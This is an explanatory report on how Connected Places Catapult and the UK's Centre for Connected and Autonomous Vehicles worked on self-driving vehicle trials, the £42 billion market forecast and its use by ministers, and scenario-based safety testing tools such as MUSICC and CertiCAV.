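# Connected Places Catapult and the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles: their work on UK self-driving vehicle policy

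## The two organisations and the trials they worked on

Connected Places Catapult (the Catapult) is a British innovation centre for transport and the built environment, part-funded by government. The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CCAV) is the government's policy unit for self-driving vehicles. They have worked together since the government created CCAV in 2015, though a predecessor, the Transport Systems Catapult, did the Catapult's share of the work until 2019. Between them, the two Catapults have joined vehicle trials, written market studies, built tools for judging whether a self-driving vehicle is safe, and advised on regulation. In 2024 Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act, the legal framework for self-driving vehicles, which the Catapult says its experts "helped inform". How much they informed it depends partly on who asked for each piece of work, who paid for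 it, and who set the question.

### What a Catapult is and where its money comes from

Catapults are private, not-for-profit research organisations that help firms turn research into products. Innovate UK, the national innovation agency, began setting them up with public money in 2011, reasoning that small companies can rarely afford their own test facilities and specialists. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) counted nine Catapults at more than 50 sites in its *2023 Update to the 'Catapult Network Review'*.

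Innovate UK pays each Catapult a core grant. These grants total £1.6 billion across the network for April 2023 to March 2028, up from £1.2 billion in the previous five years. Catapults also compete for research grants, usually as one partner among several. DSIT reported that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public funding body that includes Innovate UK, has dropped the rules that kept Catapults from seeking eligibility for some of its grants. The rest of their income comes from work that customers commission.

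The Department for Transport (DfT) is a large customer of Connected Places Catapult. When the Catapult announced a renewed grant agreement with DfT, it said the two had worked together on more than 100 projects. Much of this work is unrelated to self-driving vehicles. For example, the Catapult runs a DfT grant scheme that has paid over £12 million to more than 350 inventors, for projects such as kite-powered tugboats and an app to guide visually impaired people through railway stations. It also runs a £7 million freight programme.

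Connected Places Catapult was formed by merging the Transport Systems Catapult and the Future Cities Catapult. The government announced the merger in 2018, in *£215 million additional investment for UK innovation centres*, and said the new organisation would have sites in Milton Keynes and London. The £215 million was for four centres, including these two. Connected Places Catapult's *8,468 jobs and £698m investment linked to innovation support* dates the new organisation to April 2019.

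### CCAV, from joint unit to part of DfT

Responsibility for self-driving vehicles was split between two government departments. DfT was in charge of the roads and the vehicle rules, while the business department had the car industry and much of the research money. By 2014 the government was already funding driverless-car trials in cities, but no single team was in charge of the subject. The government set up CCAV to fix this. CSaP, the Centre for Science and Policy at Cambridge, described CCAV in its early days as a new joint unit of the two departments and a single point of contact for companies and universities. Its priorities included scoping research competitions.

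Those competitions became a big part of CCAV's work. CCAV's *UK Connected & Autonomous Vehicle Research & Development Projects 2018* (2018) sets out three lines of work: regulation, research grants, and match-funded test sites. By then the government had put £120 million, and industry a further £68 million, into over 70 projects with more than 200 partners. Innovate UK ran the competitions on CCAV's behalf, so both names appear on most of the trials described below.

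The business department has changed its name several times since, and CCAV stayed a joint unit through most of those changes. BusinessCloud still described it as one in a report on grants for self-driving shuttles and buses. CCAV is now part of DfT and no longer a joint unit, according to its government page, *Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, and its stated task is to put the 2024 Act into effect.

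### Some terms

A self-driving vehicle can drive itself for at least part of a journey without a person controlling or monitoring it. Older documents use the term "connected and autonomous vehicle" (CAV), which is broader and also covers cars that only exchange data. The automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives the vehicle. Its operational design domain is the range of roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which it is designed to work.

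The standards body SAE International defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 it handles both while the driver keeps watching the road. A level 3 system does the driving, but a person must take over when prompted. At level 4 nobody needs to take over as long as the vehicle stays within its operational design domain, and level 5 has no such limits. In its 2018 competition for pilot services, CCAV asked for level 4 or above. But for trials on public roads, the government's Code of Practice required a driver, inside or outside the vehicle, to be ready to resume control.

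### Four ways of working together

The government sometimes commissions studies from the Catapult, such as the market forecasts that the Catapult and its predecessor wrote for CCAV. Sometimes the government and the Catapult build something together. The UK government's 2020 booklet *Connected and Automated Vehicles* describes MUSICC, a catalogue of driving scenarios for testing, as a project led by DfT and the Catapult. The Catapult has also brought companies together so that officials could hear from them, as it did for a workshop on in-vehicle data.

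The fourth way is the consortium, which produced the best-known trials. A group of companies, universities and councils bids for a CCAV grant. CCAV decides what the competition is for, but the group designs its own research, and the Catapult does the share the partners have agreed. CCAV may learn something useful from the results, but it has not asked the Catapult for advice, so a grant to a project that includes the Catapult is weak evidence that the Catapult shaped policy.

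### The pods that came before CCAV

The Transport Systems Catapult was working on self-driving vehicles before CCAV existed. Its LUTZ Pathfinder project tested whether small two-seat electric pods could drive themselves slowly along pavements and through pedestrian areas in Milton Keynes. RDM Group, a Coventry engineering firm, built the pods. Robotics researchers at Oxford University developed the software, and their spin-out company, Oxbotica, continued the work. The Catapult showed the first pod to the public in February 2015, and in October 2016 a pod drove itself among pedestrians near the town's railway station.

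The Catapult ran this project itself, which it seldom did later. Both suppliers later won money from CCAV's competitions. CCAV's 2018 list shows RDM Group developing a self-driving shuttle for the Cambridge busway, with a grant of about £2.5 million. It also lists Oxbotica as the contact for DRIVEN, a project to run a fleet of vehicles between London and Oxford, with a grant of £8.6 million. Connected Places Catapult names RDM's offshoot Aurrigo and Oxbotica (now called Oxa) among the companies it has supported. That is fair, but other projects also helped. According to the UK government booklet, UK Autodrive, a £19.4 million trial in Milton Keynes and Coventry under the engineering firm Arup, helped to launch Aurrigo.

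### The consortium projects

HumanDrive is the best known of the trials. Nissan led it, and CCAV funded it through Innovate UK. The partners aimed to build a car that drove in a "natural" way, with a control system that used machine learning to imitate human driving. They planned to test it in simulation, then on a private track, and finally on public roads. In November 2019, at the end of 30 months' work, a car covered 230 miles across the country in live traffic, more than the roughly 200 the partners had promised. Connected Places Catapult calls this the longest and most complex journey by an autonomous vehicle on UK roads. The Catapult's own share of the work is less clear, because in CCAV's 2018 list the Transport Systems Catapult appears only as the address for press enquiries.

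MuCCA (Multi-Car Collision Avoidance) was a £4.6 million project to prevent motorway pile-ups, led by the testing company Applus IDIADA with funding from Innovate UK and CCAV. When one car detected an incident, it shared the information with the others by radio. The cars' computers then worked out manoeuvres that would avoid both the obstacle and each other, and steered accordingly. The cars managed this on test tracks, in replicas of real motorway scenarios. Applus IDIADA's technical lead called it a world first for real cars. Traffic in which most cars have human drivers is a harder problem because the system must predict what those drivers will do, so Cranfield University modelled their behaviour. Connected Places Catapult's *Connected and autonomous (CAV) vehicle project could end motorway pileups* gives specific roles for several partners: Cranfield wrote algorithms, Cosworth worked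 on laser sensors and machine vision, and SBD Automotive looked for ways an attacker might interfere. The Catapult's chief executive said only that the Catapult had used its experience to "support" the consortium.

The Catapult's part is much clearer in two projects that drew less attention. In the 2018 list, the Transport Systems Catapult is VeriCAV's project lead and the partner in charge of publicising the results, while HORIBA MIRA, a vehicle-testing firm, is industry lead. Grants covered £2.38 million of the project's £3.36 million cost. The eight partners planned a framework to test automated driving systems in simulation without a person having to write each test. It would generate a driving situation, run it, and use the result to choose the next one. The other vehicles and people in the simulation would behave like human road users, and physical tests would check that the simulation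 matched reality. The partners planned to validate the framework by October 2020. This work matters more for regulation than a long drive does, because a regulator also needs a way to examine a system in far more situations than anyone can stage on a road.

The other was Autonomous Valet Parking, a £1.2 million project led by the parking-data company Parkopedia. A car would drop its driver off, find a space in a multi-storey car park, and come back when called. The University of Surrey studied the maps and navigation. The Transport Systems Catapult was to develop the safety case (the documented argument that the vehicle was safe enough to operate) and study the effects such parking would have.

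FLOURISH was a three-year project in and around Bristol that studied what users, especially older people, needed from a self-driving vehicle. Atkins, an engineering consultancy, led the project, which began in 2016 and cost £5.5 million. The funding came from a £100 million government fund that CCAV administered. The partners planned trials in simulators, pods and cars, and also worked on the security of the wireless links. Connected Places Catapult lists FLOURISH among its projects and describes the research on ageing, but does not say which part of the work it did.

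Nissan then led two more projects with the Catapult as a partner, ServCity and evolvAD, and CCAV part-funded both. ServCity was meant to help cities work out how to fit self-driving vehicles into complicated urban streets. During the 21-month evolvAD project, Nissan drove its test car on narrow residential streets and rural lanes, with speed bumps, mini-roundabouts and blind bends. The Catapult had a well-defined technical task this time, which was to build an AI tool that picks out road features from aerial and satellite images. Automated driving systems rely on very detailed maps, and these are expensive to make by surveying every road. The Catapult's mapping specialists built the tool and checked its output with Nissan. The Self-Driving Industry Awards named evolvAD project of the year in October 2025.

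### Does the count of 20 hold up?

Connected Places Catapult says it has been involved in 20 programmes over about ten years. The text of CCAV's 2018 booklet links the Transport Systems Catapult to only four projects. Four is a minimum, because many entries show partners only as logos and the booklet covers most, but not all, of CCAV's projects at that date. The Catapult's own account adds three more projects.

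| Project | Lead | CCAV funding | Where the Catapult's part is on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanDrive | Nissan | Yes | CCAV's list and the Catapult |
| MuCCA | Applus IDIADA | Yes | CCAV's list and the Catapult |
| VeriCAV | HORIBA MIRA, with the Transport Systems Catapult | Yes | CCAV's list |
| Autonomous Valet Parking | Parkopedia | Yes | CCAV's list |
| FLOURISH | Atkins | Yes | The Catapult |
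| ServCity | Nissan | Yes | The Catapult |
| evolvAD | Nissan | Yes | The Catapult |

That makes seven, or nine with LUTZ Pathfinder and MUSICC. Commissioned studies could plausibly account for much of the rest, since "programmes" can be read broadly. Twenty may well be right, but it is not a count of CCAV-funded trials. Even if it were, CCAV's portfolio had passed 90 projects by 2020, so most of the scheme went ahead without the Catapult, although it took part regularly.

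### Who hands out the money now

The current grant programme is CAM (connected and automated mobility) Pathfinder, with up to £150 million in government funding to 2030. CCAV delivered its first competition, with 14 projects, according to Automotive World's *Zenzic funding to drive UK’s £3.7bn CAM sector forward*, and Innovate UK's application page, *Funding competition CCAV*, included the unit's name in its title. For the second round of feasibility studies, Zenzic named the Department for Business and Trade instead. By August 2026, responsibility had passed to that department's successor, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The industrial grants seem to have moved to the business department when CCAV became a unit of DfT alone, which would leave CCAV mainly with regulation.

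Innovate UK and Zenzic have been partners throughout. Zenzic is a company that government and the car industry set up in 2017 to coordinate the country's test sites and bring the sector together. According to Bdaily's *Funding drives UK's CAM sector forward* (2025), it has helped distribute hundreds of millions of pounds over eight years. Zenzic, rather than the Catapult, is therefore the government's dedicated convenor for self-driving vehicles.

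The Catapult is also absent from the latest winners. Zenzic's *Government funding unlocks groundbreaking vehicle developments* (2026) announced nine projects on 10 August 2026, from a self-driving excavator to winter gritters, and named the leads and partners of each. Nissan again leads one of them, a city passenger service called ADventure, this time with Warwick Manufacturing Group. The government's grant notice for one of the two competitions, *CAM Pathfinder*, requires a business, a local authority or a transport authority to lead, but allows research and technology organisations such as the Catapult to join as partners. The nine projects belong to a portfolio of 49, so the Catapult may be involved in others.

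The Catapult's core grant is also due for a decision. The present settlement ends in March 2028, and Ridgway (2026), in *Universities built the Catapults. Now they should release them*, wrote in October that the network's funding was up for renewal. UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* includes the Catapults in a £7.4 billion budget for innovative companies, covering the four years to March 2030, but gives no separate figure for them. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since promised £1 billion for regional clusters of research and industry. Salmon (2026), in *Where will the £1bn for world-leading clusters come from?*, reported that this must come from money UKRI already has. An official suggested to MPs that part of it would come from the budget for innovative companies. The Catapults could lose or gain funding as a result, since the government funds them partly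 to support such clusters.

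## Market forecasts and other evidence written for CCAV

Since 2021 ministers have said that self-driving vehicles could be worth £42 billion to the UK by 2035 and create 38,000 jobs. Both figures come from a market forecast that CCAV commissioned from the Catapult and two consultancies, Element Energy and Cambridge Econometrics. The forecast is probably the Catapult's most quoted work for CCAV. But about 85% of the £42 billion is the price of the vehicles without the self-driving technology. CCAV itself also supplied the most important assumption, how many people will buy the vehicles.

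### Who wrote the forecasts

CCAV commissioned the first edition, *Market Forecast for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), from the Transport Systems Catapult and the same two consultancies. The consultancies' staff wrote the text, a technologist at the Catapult authorised it, and both the Catapult and CCAV commented on drafts. According to the introduction, CCAV needed the figures to "build a business case for UK government support", including for research it was already funding.

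The second edition is Connected Places Catapult's *Market Forecast For Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*. The three organisations did the work between February 2019 and February 2020, just before the pandemic, and the government published it in January 2021. They wrote that the 2017 figures had "helped to justify investment in the sector", so CCAV seems to have used them as it intended. The government's publication page names DfT as the client, which is consistent with the report being written for CCAV, then a joint unit of DfT and the business department.

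### From car sales to £41.7 billion

The forecasters started with expected total vehicle sales. For 2035, they forecast UK sales of 3.2 million cars and about 550,000 vans, lorries and buses.

They then needed the share of these that would be self-driving, defined as level 3 or above. CCAV produced the UK scenarios with an internal model, and the Catapult and Element Energy checked them. In the model, adoption follows an S-shaped curve. A few early buyers pay high prices, their purchases bring costs down, ordinary buyers follow, and growth slows as the market fills up. In the central scenario, 14% of new cars in 2035 are level 3 and 26% are level 4 or 5, which gives the 40% that ministers later quoted. Adoption lags cars by three years for buses, five for vans and eight for lorries. The result is 1.36 million self-driving vehicles sold in 2035, 1.29 million of them cars.

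The value of each vehicle has two parts: the base vehicle, and the package of sensors, computers and software that does the driving. In the forecast, a level 3 package costs the manufacturer £3,077 when it first appears and £2,388 by 2035. A level 4 or 5 package costs £5,417 in 2025 and £4,247 in 2035. Only the hardware gets cheaper, because companies told the forecasters they would license the software and have to keep updating it.

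The published figures are enough to rebuild the total roughly. About 490,000 of the vehicles are level 3 and 870,000 are level 4 or 5. At 2035 prices their packages cost manufacturers £1.2 billion and £3.7 billion, or £4.9 billion together. A mark-up of 30% takes this to £6.3 billion, close to the £6.4 billion that the forecasters give for the UK technology market. (The main text gives the mark-up as 50% and a footnote gives it as 30%. The footnote fits the results better.)

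The base vehicles are worth far more than the technology. A standard car sells for £25,792 in 2035, so 1.29 million cars come to about £33 billion, and vans, lorries and buses bring the total to about £35 billion. Adding the technology gives £41.7 billion, or 6.4% of a £650 billion world market.

Most of that £41.7 billion is therefore money that people would have spent on vehicles anyway. The total includes the £6.4 billion of new spending.

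### 23,400 jobs, 38,000 jobs and "nearly 40,000"

Because imported cars don't create UK factory jobs, Connected Places Catapult and its partners estimated UK production separately from UK sales. They assumed that the country would keep its historical shares of trade in similar products, then added exports to UK sales and subtracted imports. This gave £24.3 billion of vehicle production in 2035. At about two jobs per £1 million of output, that would support 49,000 jobs in building self-driving vehicles, which would mostly replace jobs in building conventional ones.

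One step in this calculation looks wrong. The forecasters say they assume that imports meet 42% of UK demand for the vehicles, or about £15 billion, but they subtract £22 billion. Using the lower figure would raise the estimates of UK production and jobs.

The forecast was that the UK would import much of the hardware for self-driving technology, especially sensors, but write most of its own software. This gave £4.4 billion of UK output and 23,400 direct jobs, 80% of them in software. Official multipliers, which estimate how many supply-chain jobs each direct job supports, added another 14,600, for a total of 38,000, rounded up to "nearly 40,000".

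The forecasters describe the 23,400 direct jobs as "net additional" because the packages are extra components that conventional cars don't have. That is reasonable for manufacturing, but they did not subtract jobs that might be lost elsewhere, such as in taxi driving or motor insurance, so 38,000 is not an estimate of the net effect on UK employment.

### Why the UK estimate rose by 42%

The 2017 edition valued the UK market in 2035 at £28 billion, which is £29.3 billion in 2019 prices. The new figure of £41.7 billion is 42% higher. The forecasters also cut their estimate of the world market from £935 billion to £650 billion, mainly because they expected slower uptake in regions such as Asia.

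In one passage the forecasters attribute the UK rise to higher technology costs outweighing lower vehicle numbers. But in their own footnote, forecast UK sales for 2035 rise from 1.16 million to 1.36 million, or 17%. The average value of each vehicle also rose, from about £25,300 to £30,700, or 21%. Together these account for the 42% rise. Vehicles cost more partly because the forecasters now expected many to be electric, and partly because they expected the self-driving packages to stay expensive for longer.

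The forecast for the technology market rose from £2.8 billion in the 2017 edition to £6.4 billion in the 2020 edition. Some of this increase is probably due to a change in counting, since the 2017 figure leaves out the manufacturer's mark-up and the 2020 figure seems to include it. The forecast for jobs in the technology and its supply chain rose from 9,900 to 38,000. The forecasters attribute a similar jump in vehicle-building jobs to a new method and warn readers not to compare the two editions.

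### What ministers and industry did with the figures

Rachel Maclean, then a transport minister, launched the forecast at the CES technology conference on 13 January 2021. The UK government's announcement, *UK on the cusp of a transport revolution*, presented it as "the full economic value of self-driving vehicles in the UK", but the forecast left out safety, congestion, travel time and the effects on other industries. Transform Industry's *Connected autonomous transport will be worth 42 billion to UK, says government* treated the number as in effect an official estimate. It also suggested that each job would be worth nearly £1 million, a calculation that divides the price of whole cars by the number of jobs in technology. The article correctly warned that not all of the 40% of new cars would be fully autonomous.

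In June 2021 CCAV used the forecast in *Call for Evidence on The Future of Connected and Automated Mobility*, published on the website of the business department, BEIS. The background text gave the forecast's 38,000 jobs as the sum of 23,400 and 14,600. In the foreword, the investment minister Lord Grimstone wrote that the market could be worth "as much as £42 billion". The government reused this wording in its August 2022 policy paper, *Connected & Automated Mobility 2025* (*CAM 2025*), and added "as many as 38,000 jobs". These phrases make a central estimate sound like a maximum, although the forecasters' high scenario is about twice as large.

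techUK, a trade association for technology companies, then gave the same figures back to Parliament in written evidence to a committee. It also warned that the UK was losing pace to the United States and the European Union. These two points pull against each other, because the £41.7 billion depends on the UK being one of the world's leading markets.

When the government brought forward its pilots of self-driving taxis and buses in June 2025, it said in *Driving innovation* (2025) that self-driving vehicles could "add £42 billion to the UK economy" by 2035 and bring 38,000 jobs. The release gives no source, but both figures match the forecast.

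This is a much bigger claim than the forecasters made. The value of sales includes materials, parts and £22 billion of imported vehicles, none of which adds to the UK economy. An industry's contribution is usually measured by gross value added, which subtracts the cost of inputs. For 2035, the forecasters put this at £6.3 billion for making the vehicles and £2.7 billion for making the technology, and regarded only the second as additional. Including the technology's supply chain gives £3.9 billion a year, less than a tenth of the figure in the release. The government has since repeated the £42 billion and "up to 38,000 jobs" figures in *Next step on the UK rollout of self-driving vehicles*.

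Connected Places Catapult has been more careful with the number. *A glimpse into the near-future of autonomous road transport* gives £41.7 billion as the forecast value of the UK market and says most of it depends on level 4 vehicles.

### How the forecasts compare with events

The 2017 edition's central forecast was for UK sales of self-driving vehicles to reach £6 billion in 2020 and £19 billion in 2025. The 2020 edition raised the long-term forecast but cut the 2025 figure by more than 90%, to £1.5 billion, or about 44,000 cars, with a range from 19,000 to 220,000.

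Even £1.5 billion was probably too high. In June 2025 the government was still preparing for the first commercial services without a safety driver. It planned small pilots for spring 2026 and expected the 2024 Act to take full effect only in the second half of 2027. In mid-2026 CCAV was inviting operators to apply for the pilots and asking the public to comment on draft safety principles. There seems to be no official count of level 3 cars sold in 2025, but it is unlikely that enough were available for 44,000 sales.

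The market could still reach £41.7 billion despite the late start, because the central scenario puts it at only £11.2 billion by 2030, with most of the growth coming after that. Investors are also still interested in the UK. The self-driving company Wayve, for example, has raised over $1 billion.

The assumption that the UK would lead looks worse. The forecasters treated the UK as "the epicentre of CAV innovation and uptake", with North America somewhat behind. By June 2025 the American company Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid driverless trips a week in US cities, while the UK was still a year from its first pilots. The forecasters did model a variant in which the UK and North America grow at the same rate until 2025, after which North America accelerates and the UK falls behind. In that variant, the UK market reaches £17.8 billion in 2035, less than half the central figure.

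| UK in 2035 | Low | Central | High | North America pulls ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicle sales | £16.2bn | £41.7bn | £82.4bn | £17.8bn |
| Gross value added from the technology | £0.9bn | £2.7bn | £6.3bn | £1.3bn |
| Direct jobs in the technology | 8,000 | 23,400 | 53,800 | 11,400 |
| Direct jobs building the vehicles | 18,800 | 49,000 | 108,100 | 25,400 |

So far, events look more like the last column than the central one. Even the last column's figures may be too high, because they start from the same £1.5 billion in 2025.

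### Can a promoter of the industry forecast its size?

The Catapult's job includes helping the self-driving industry grow, and CCAV wanted an estimate that would support its case for public money, so neither had much reason to produce a low one. The forecasters consulted companies including FiveAI and Oxbotica, both of which had received government research support. Ministers announced that researchers expected 40% of new cars to have self-driving capabilities, but CCAV, the ministers' own policy unit, had supplied that figure as an assumption.

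Several points count in the forecasters' favour. The Bank of England and the Office for National Statistics reviewed their approach to the economic analysis, though this would not have tested CCAV's uptake scenarios. The forecasters reduced UK uptake in their high scenario from 100% of sales to 69%. They also used a figure of £16 billion for the world market in 2025, when a commercial research firm was predicting the equivalent of £445 billion by 2026.

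An earlier study, KPMG's *Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), had a foreword from the head of the car industry's trade body and forecast £51 billion in benefits and over 300,000 jobs. KPMG counted wider benefits such as the value of time saved, which the Catapult and its partners chose to leave out, so the totals are not directly comparable.

They also warned that there was no consensus on costs or on what consumers wanted, and that the pandemic had added to the uncertainty. Their forecast of direct technology jobs fell to 18,700 if software made up a smaller share of each package, and rose to 34,300 if British firms proved more competitive than in the past.

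The forecast's optimism comes mainly from its uptake scenarios and the UK's assumed lead. Readers can find both in the full forecast and adjust for them, but they can't do this from the press releases, where ministers quoted the central figures without the range.

### The in-vehicle data workshop

CCAV also wanted evidence on what to do with the data that modern vehicles produce, such as their location, speed and the condition of their parts. It started a project on this, and the Catapult brought 39 people together for a workshop in Milton Keynes on 5 June 2019. The Catapult's case study lists Jaguar Land Rover, insurers, Transport for London, the data-protection regulator and several parts of government among those present. The Catapult also introduced three small companies to CCAV.

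Participants voted on which benefits and risks mattered most, under the themes of safety and consumer empowerment. They then drew up actions for government, industry and universities, some to start at once and others to run to 2025 and beyond. The case study gives no vote counts. The white paper that followed picked out five uses:

- monitoring how people drive
- finding ice and potholes
- predicting when parts will fail
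- planning journeys
- spotting incidents from changes in traffic

The main barriers were that companies did not want to share data with competitors, nobody was sure who owned the data, and councils had little to spend. The British Vehicle Rental and Leasing Association (BVRLA) took part and confirmed in *Unlocking the benefits of in-vehicle data* that the white paper reflected its members' concerns about access and trust. This suggests that the Catapult passed on what it heard, including complaints.

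The Catapult recommended a consortium to coordinate the work. In Connected Places Catapult's *How in-vehicle data can improve UK road safety*, CCAV's head, Iain Forbes, called the plan "a useful contribution", a polite comment that did not commit CCAV to any action. The Catapult said it was discussing next steps with the Department for Transport's (DfT's) data team, such as an industry taskforce or including its recommendations in DfT's data strategy. DfT later published *Connected vehicle data research*, which CAM 2025 cites. It covers a related subject, data shared between vehicles and road authorities, but there is no sign that it grew out of the workshop.

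### The decarbonisation report

Connected Places Catapult's *The CAV Decarbonisation Paradox* (2020) examines whether self-driving vehicles would raise or lower the UK's carbon emissions. The Catapult reviewed existing research and concluded that the effect was unclear. The vehicles could drive more efficiently and smooth traffic, but they could also make car travel so easy and cheap that people would do much more of it.

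The Catapult assumed that all level 4 vehicles would be electric and set out four scenarios for 2035, which differ in how much driving is automated and whether people own or share their cars. For each scenario, it considered the number of vehicles made, the emissions from making each vehicle, the miles driven, the emissions per mile, and the infrastructure. It expected electricity to become much cleaner by 2035, so extra miles would matter less than they do today and manufacturing would matter more.

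It then suggested policies to test, including charging for road use and discouraging empty journeys. It proposed choosing between them by estimating each policy's effect in every scenario and weighting the results by how likely each scenario was. The Catapult had not yet done this modelling, so the report is mainly a plan for further research.

It also noted that if sharing let people travel as much with half as many vehicles, emissions would fall, but so would the size of the car industry. The market forecast leaves out this conflict and assumes that total car sales keep rising.

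CCAV does not appear to have commissioned the 2020 report. In the introduction, the Catapult names DfT as the client for an unpublished 2016 study on the same subject by the Transport Systems Catapult, and for a separate programme on zero-emission transport. It names no client for this report, which suggests that it did the work on its own initiative.

The government nevertheless referred to the report in *CAM 2025*. One of the endnotes on emissions cites Connected Places Catapult's news page, *CAV Decarbonisation Paradox Report Launched*, rather than the report itself. The citation shows that officials knew of the work, but not that it changed the policy.

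## Tools and methods for judging whether a self-driving vehicle is safe

Britain has traditionally judged cars through type approval, the process by which a regulator accepts a new model for sale, and drivers through the driving test. An automated driving system is part of the car but does the driver's job, so the regulator also has to judge how well it drives. The Catapult worked on this problem in two projects. MUSICC is a catalogue of driving situations for testing vehicles, and CertiCAV is a proposed method for setting requirements and checking them. DfT, rather than CCAV, led MUSICC with the Catapult and commissioned CertiCAV.

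### Why road miles are not enough

Fatal crashes are too rare for a vehicle's safety to be judged by driving it on public roads and counting the crashes. Saigol (2019), in *Vision for MUSICC*, quoted a calculation by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. To show that a system causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet of 100 vehicles would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That would take 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

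Most of those miles would also be uneventful. In a simulator, a tester can go straight to the difficult moments and run many tests at once without putting anyone in danger. But the simulation must accurately reproduce the road, the weather, the vehicle's sensors and the behaviour of other people.

In *Extending automotive certification processes to handle autonomous vehicles*, Saigol (2019) wrote that a regulator would need such tests to work with any design and to vary at random, so that manufacturers can't design a system just to pass them. A tester must still be able to repeat any individual test. The regulator would probably have to treat the system as a black box, observing its inputs and the vehicle's behaviour but not the software, because manufacturers were reluctant to give access to it.

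### Scenarios and operating conditions

A driving scenario describes the road, the other road users and what they do. MUSICC uses three levels of detail, taken from the German research project PEGASUS. For example, a functional scenario might describe in plain words a car in the next lane cutting in ahead of the test vehicle. The logical version specifies the road and gives ranges for the rest, such as a gap of 5 to 40 metres. The concrete version has a single value for everything, such as a gap of 12 metres. One logical scenario can therefore supply thousands of concrete ones.

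A vehicle only needs to handle scenarios within its operational design domain. A campus shuttle, for example, does not need to handle motorway traffic. But the standard SAE definition lets a developer choose any set of conditions for this domain, including one that leaves out all the difficult ones.

Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020) proposes that a level 4 vehicle's operational design domain should depend only on conditions that the vehicle can predict before it enters them. The domain could be "urban roads in daylight" but not "motorways where nobody overtakes", because another driver might overtake at any time. For the same reason, the developer of a motorway system could not exclude cars that cut in.

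### How MUSICC works

MUSICC began in April 2018 under the Transport Systems Catapult and ended in March 2020. It was a proof of concept, meant to show that regulators could store and share test scenarios in a common form.

A scenario's author writes one concrete version in OpenSCENARIO, a standard file format for describing what each road user does. A companion format, OpenDRIVE, describes the road. A separate file gives the range of values for each quantity and how likely each value is. The author then adds labels for the type of road, the weather, the manoeuvre, the other road users, and whether anyone breaks a rule. These labels cover only what matters to the test. For example, if the test is about the car in front braking suddenly, a bicycle that happens to be nearby gets no label.

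The catalogue stores all this online, with version control and an approval process. To find suitable tests, a user turns the vehicle's operational design domain into a search query. If the vehicle can't handle snow or roundabouts, the search leaves out every scenario with either label.

Searching for combinations is harder. For example, a vehicle might be able to handle roundabouts but not turn right at them. A search that rejects any scenario with both "right turn" and "roundabout" will also reject one where the vehicle turns right at a T-junction and then left at a roundabout. The vehicle should be able to handle that scenario, so it misses a test it ought to take. The Catapult acknowledged that its simple search would not be enough and called on the industry to develop a better language.

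MUSICC then generates concrete scenarios for a simulator to run. The Catapult built a link to one simulator, CARLA. The link downloads the scenarios, records what happens and scores the results. Because the scoring uses the recorded data, a tester can often change the rules and re-score old runs without repeating them.

Under the plan, developers would run the scenarios that matched their vehicle's domain, and regulators would audit the results. In the longer term, Saigol expected an independent body to run the simulations. He quoted critics who said the American aviation regulator had in effect let Boeing inspect itself.

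More than 50 organisations in 12 countries tried a test version. Connected Places Catapult then released the code under an open-source licence. A company can install a private copy, keep its own scenarios inside its firewall, and still receive the regulator's scenarios from the main catalogue.

### Deciding what counts as a pass

A regulator can make little use of a catalogue of tests without a way to mark them, and nobody could review millions of simulated drives by hand. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, by two of the Catapult's technologists (Myers and Saigol, 2020), proposed five criteria that a computer could apply.

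| What the vehicle should do | How to judge it |
|---|---|
| Never cause a collision | A single failure fails the system |
| Allow for unreasonable behaviour by others | Severity of crashes over many runs |
| Obey traffic rules | A single failure fails the system if others behave reasonably; otherwise, severity over many runs |
| Leave reasonable safety margins | Severity of lapses over many runs |
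| Behave considerately | Severity of lapses over many runs |

Some criteria have to be judged over many runs because even a good driver can't avoid every crash that someone else causes, and may have to break a minor rule to prevent something worse. Myers and Saigol considered comparing each system with a standard "reference" driver instead, but the regulator would then have to build and verify its own driving algorithm. This approach might also encourage developers to copy that algorithm.

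For the criteria that need many runs, the regulator first decides how often it will tolerate an outcome of a given severity per hour of driving. Dividing this by how often the situation arises per hour gives the acceptable share of runs:

acceptable share = tolerable rate per hour ÷ occurrences per hour

The tester compares this with the share observed in simulation. This raises the question of whether the regulator should assume that a system is unsafe until the tests show it is safe, or the reverse.

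The choice matters a great deal for fatal crashes. Myers and Saigol used the example of a limit of one fatal crash in 10 million runs. A system exactly at that limit would have a 37% chance of completing 10 million runs without a fatal crash, so that result would not prove a system safe. Proving it safe at the usual 5% significance level would take about 30 million runs without a fatal crash. Two fatal crashes in 10 million runs would not prove a system unsafe either. Myers and Saigol put the probability of this result at 18% for a system at the limit, but that is the chance of exactly two crashes. The relevant figure is the chance of two or more, which is 26% and makes their point stronger.

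They suggested also counting less serious events, such as driving too close, on the principle that minor and major accidents tend to rise and fall together. This would need far fewer runs, but the principle comes from workplace safety and may not hold for software.

### CertiCAV and its client

Myers and Saigol left open what the detailed rules should be and how safe is safe enough. The Catapult took up those questions in the CertiCAV project with WMG, an engineering research group at the University of Warwick. DfT commissioned the project, according to Connected Places Catapult's *Assuring the safety of connected and autonomous vehicles*. CCAV was linked to CertiCAV through CAVPASS, a programme CCAV set up in 2019 that the UK government booklet describes as a project to create a new safety regime. CertiCAV was meant to supply ideas for CAVPASS, which also covered areas of safety and security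 that CertiCAV did not.

The main report, the *CertiCAV Assurance Paper* of June 2021, covers how highly automated vehicles behave and how to approve them before they reach the market. Its requirements come from safety goals, such as avoiding collisions, and the existing rules of the road. The project gave these requirements measurable indicators so that a tester could check them. *A review of CAV safety benchmarking* (2021), from BSI, the national standards body, credits the project with nine principles of good driving, a library of driving behaviours and a version of the Highway Code for machines. How the rules apply depends on the vehicle's operational design domain, which also affects how it should stop safely when it can't continue.

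The Catapult counted two other ideas among its main contributions. One was that a developer should specify a "Highly Automated SuperSystem", which seems to cover the vehicle and the other systems it relies on. The other was "Deployment Risk Classifications", classes of risk for different uses, which would presumably let a regulator examine a fast motorway car more closely than a slow shuttle on a private road.

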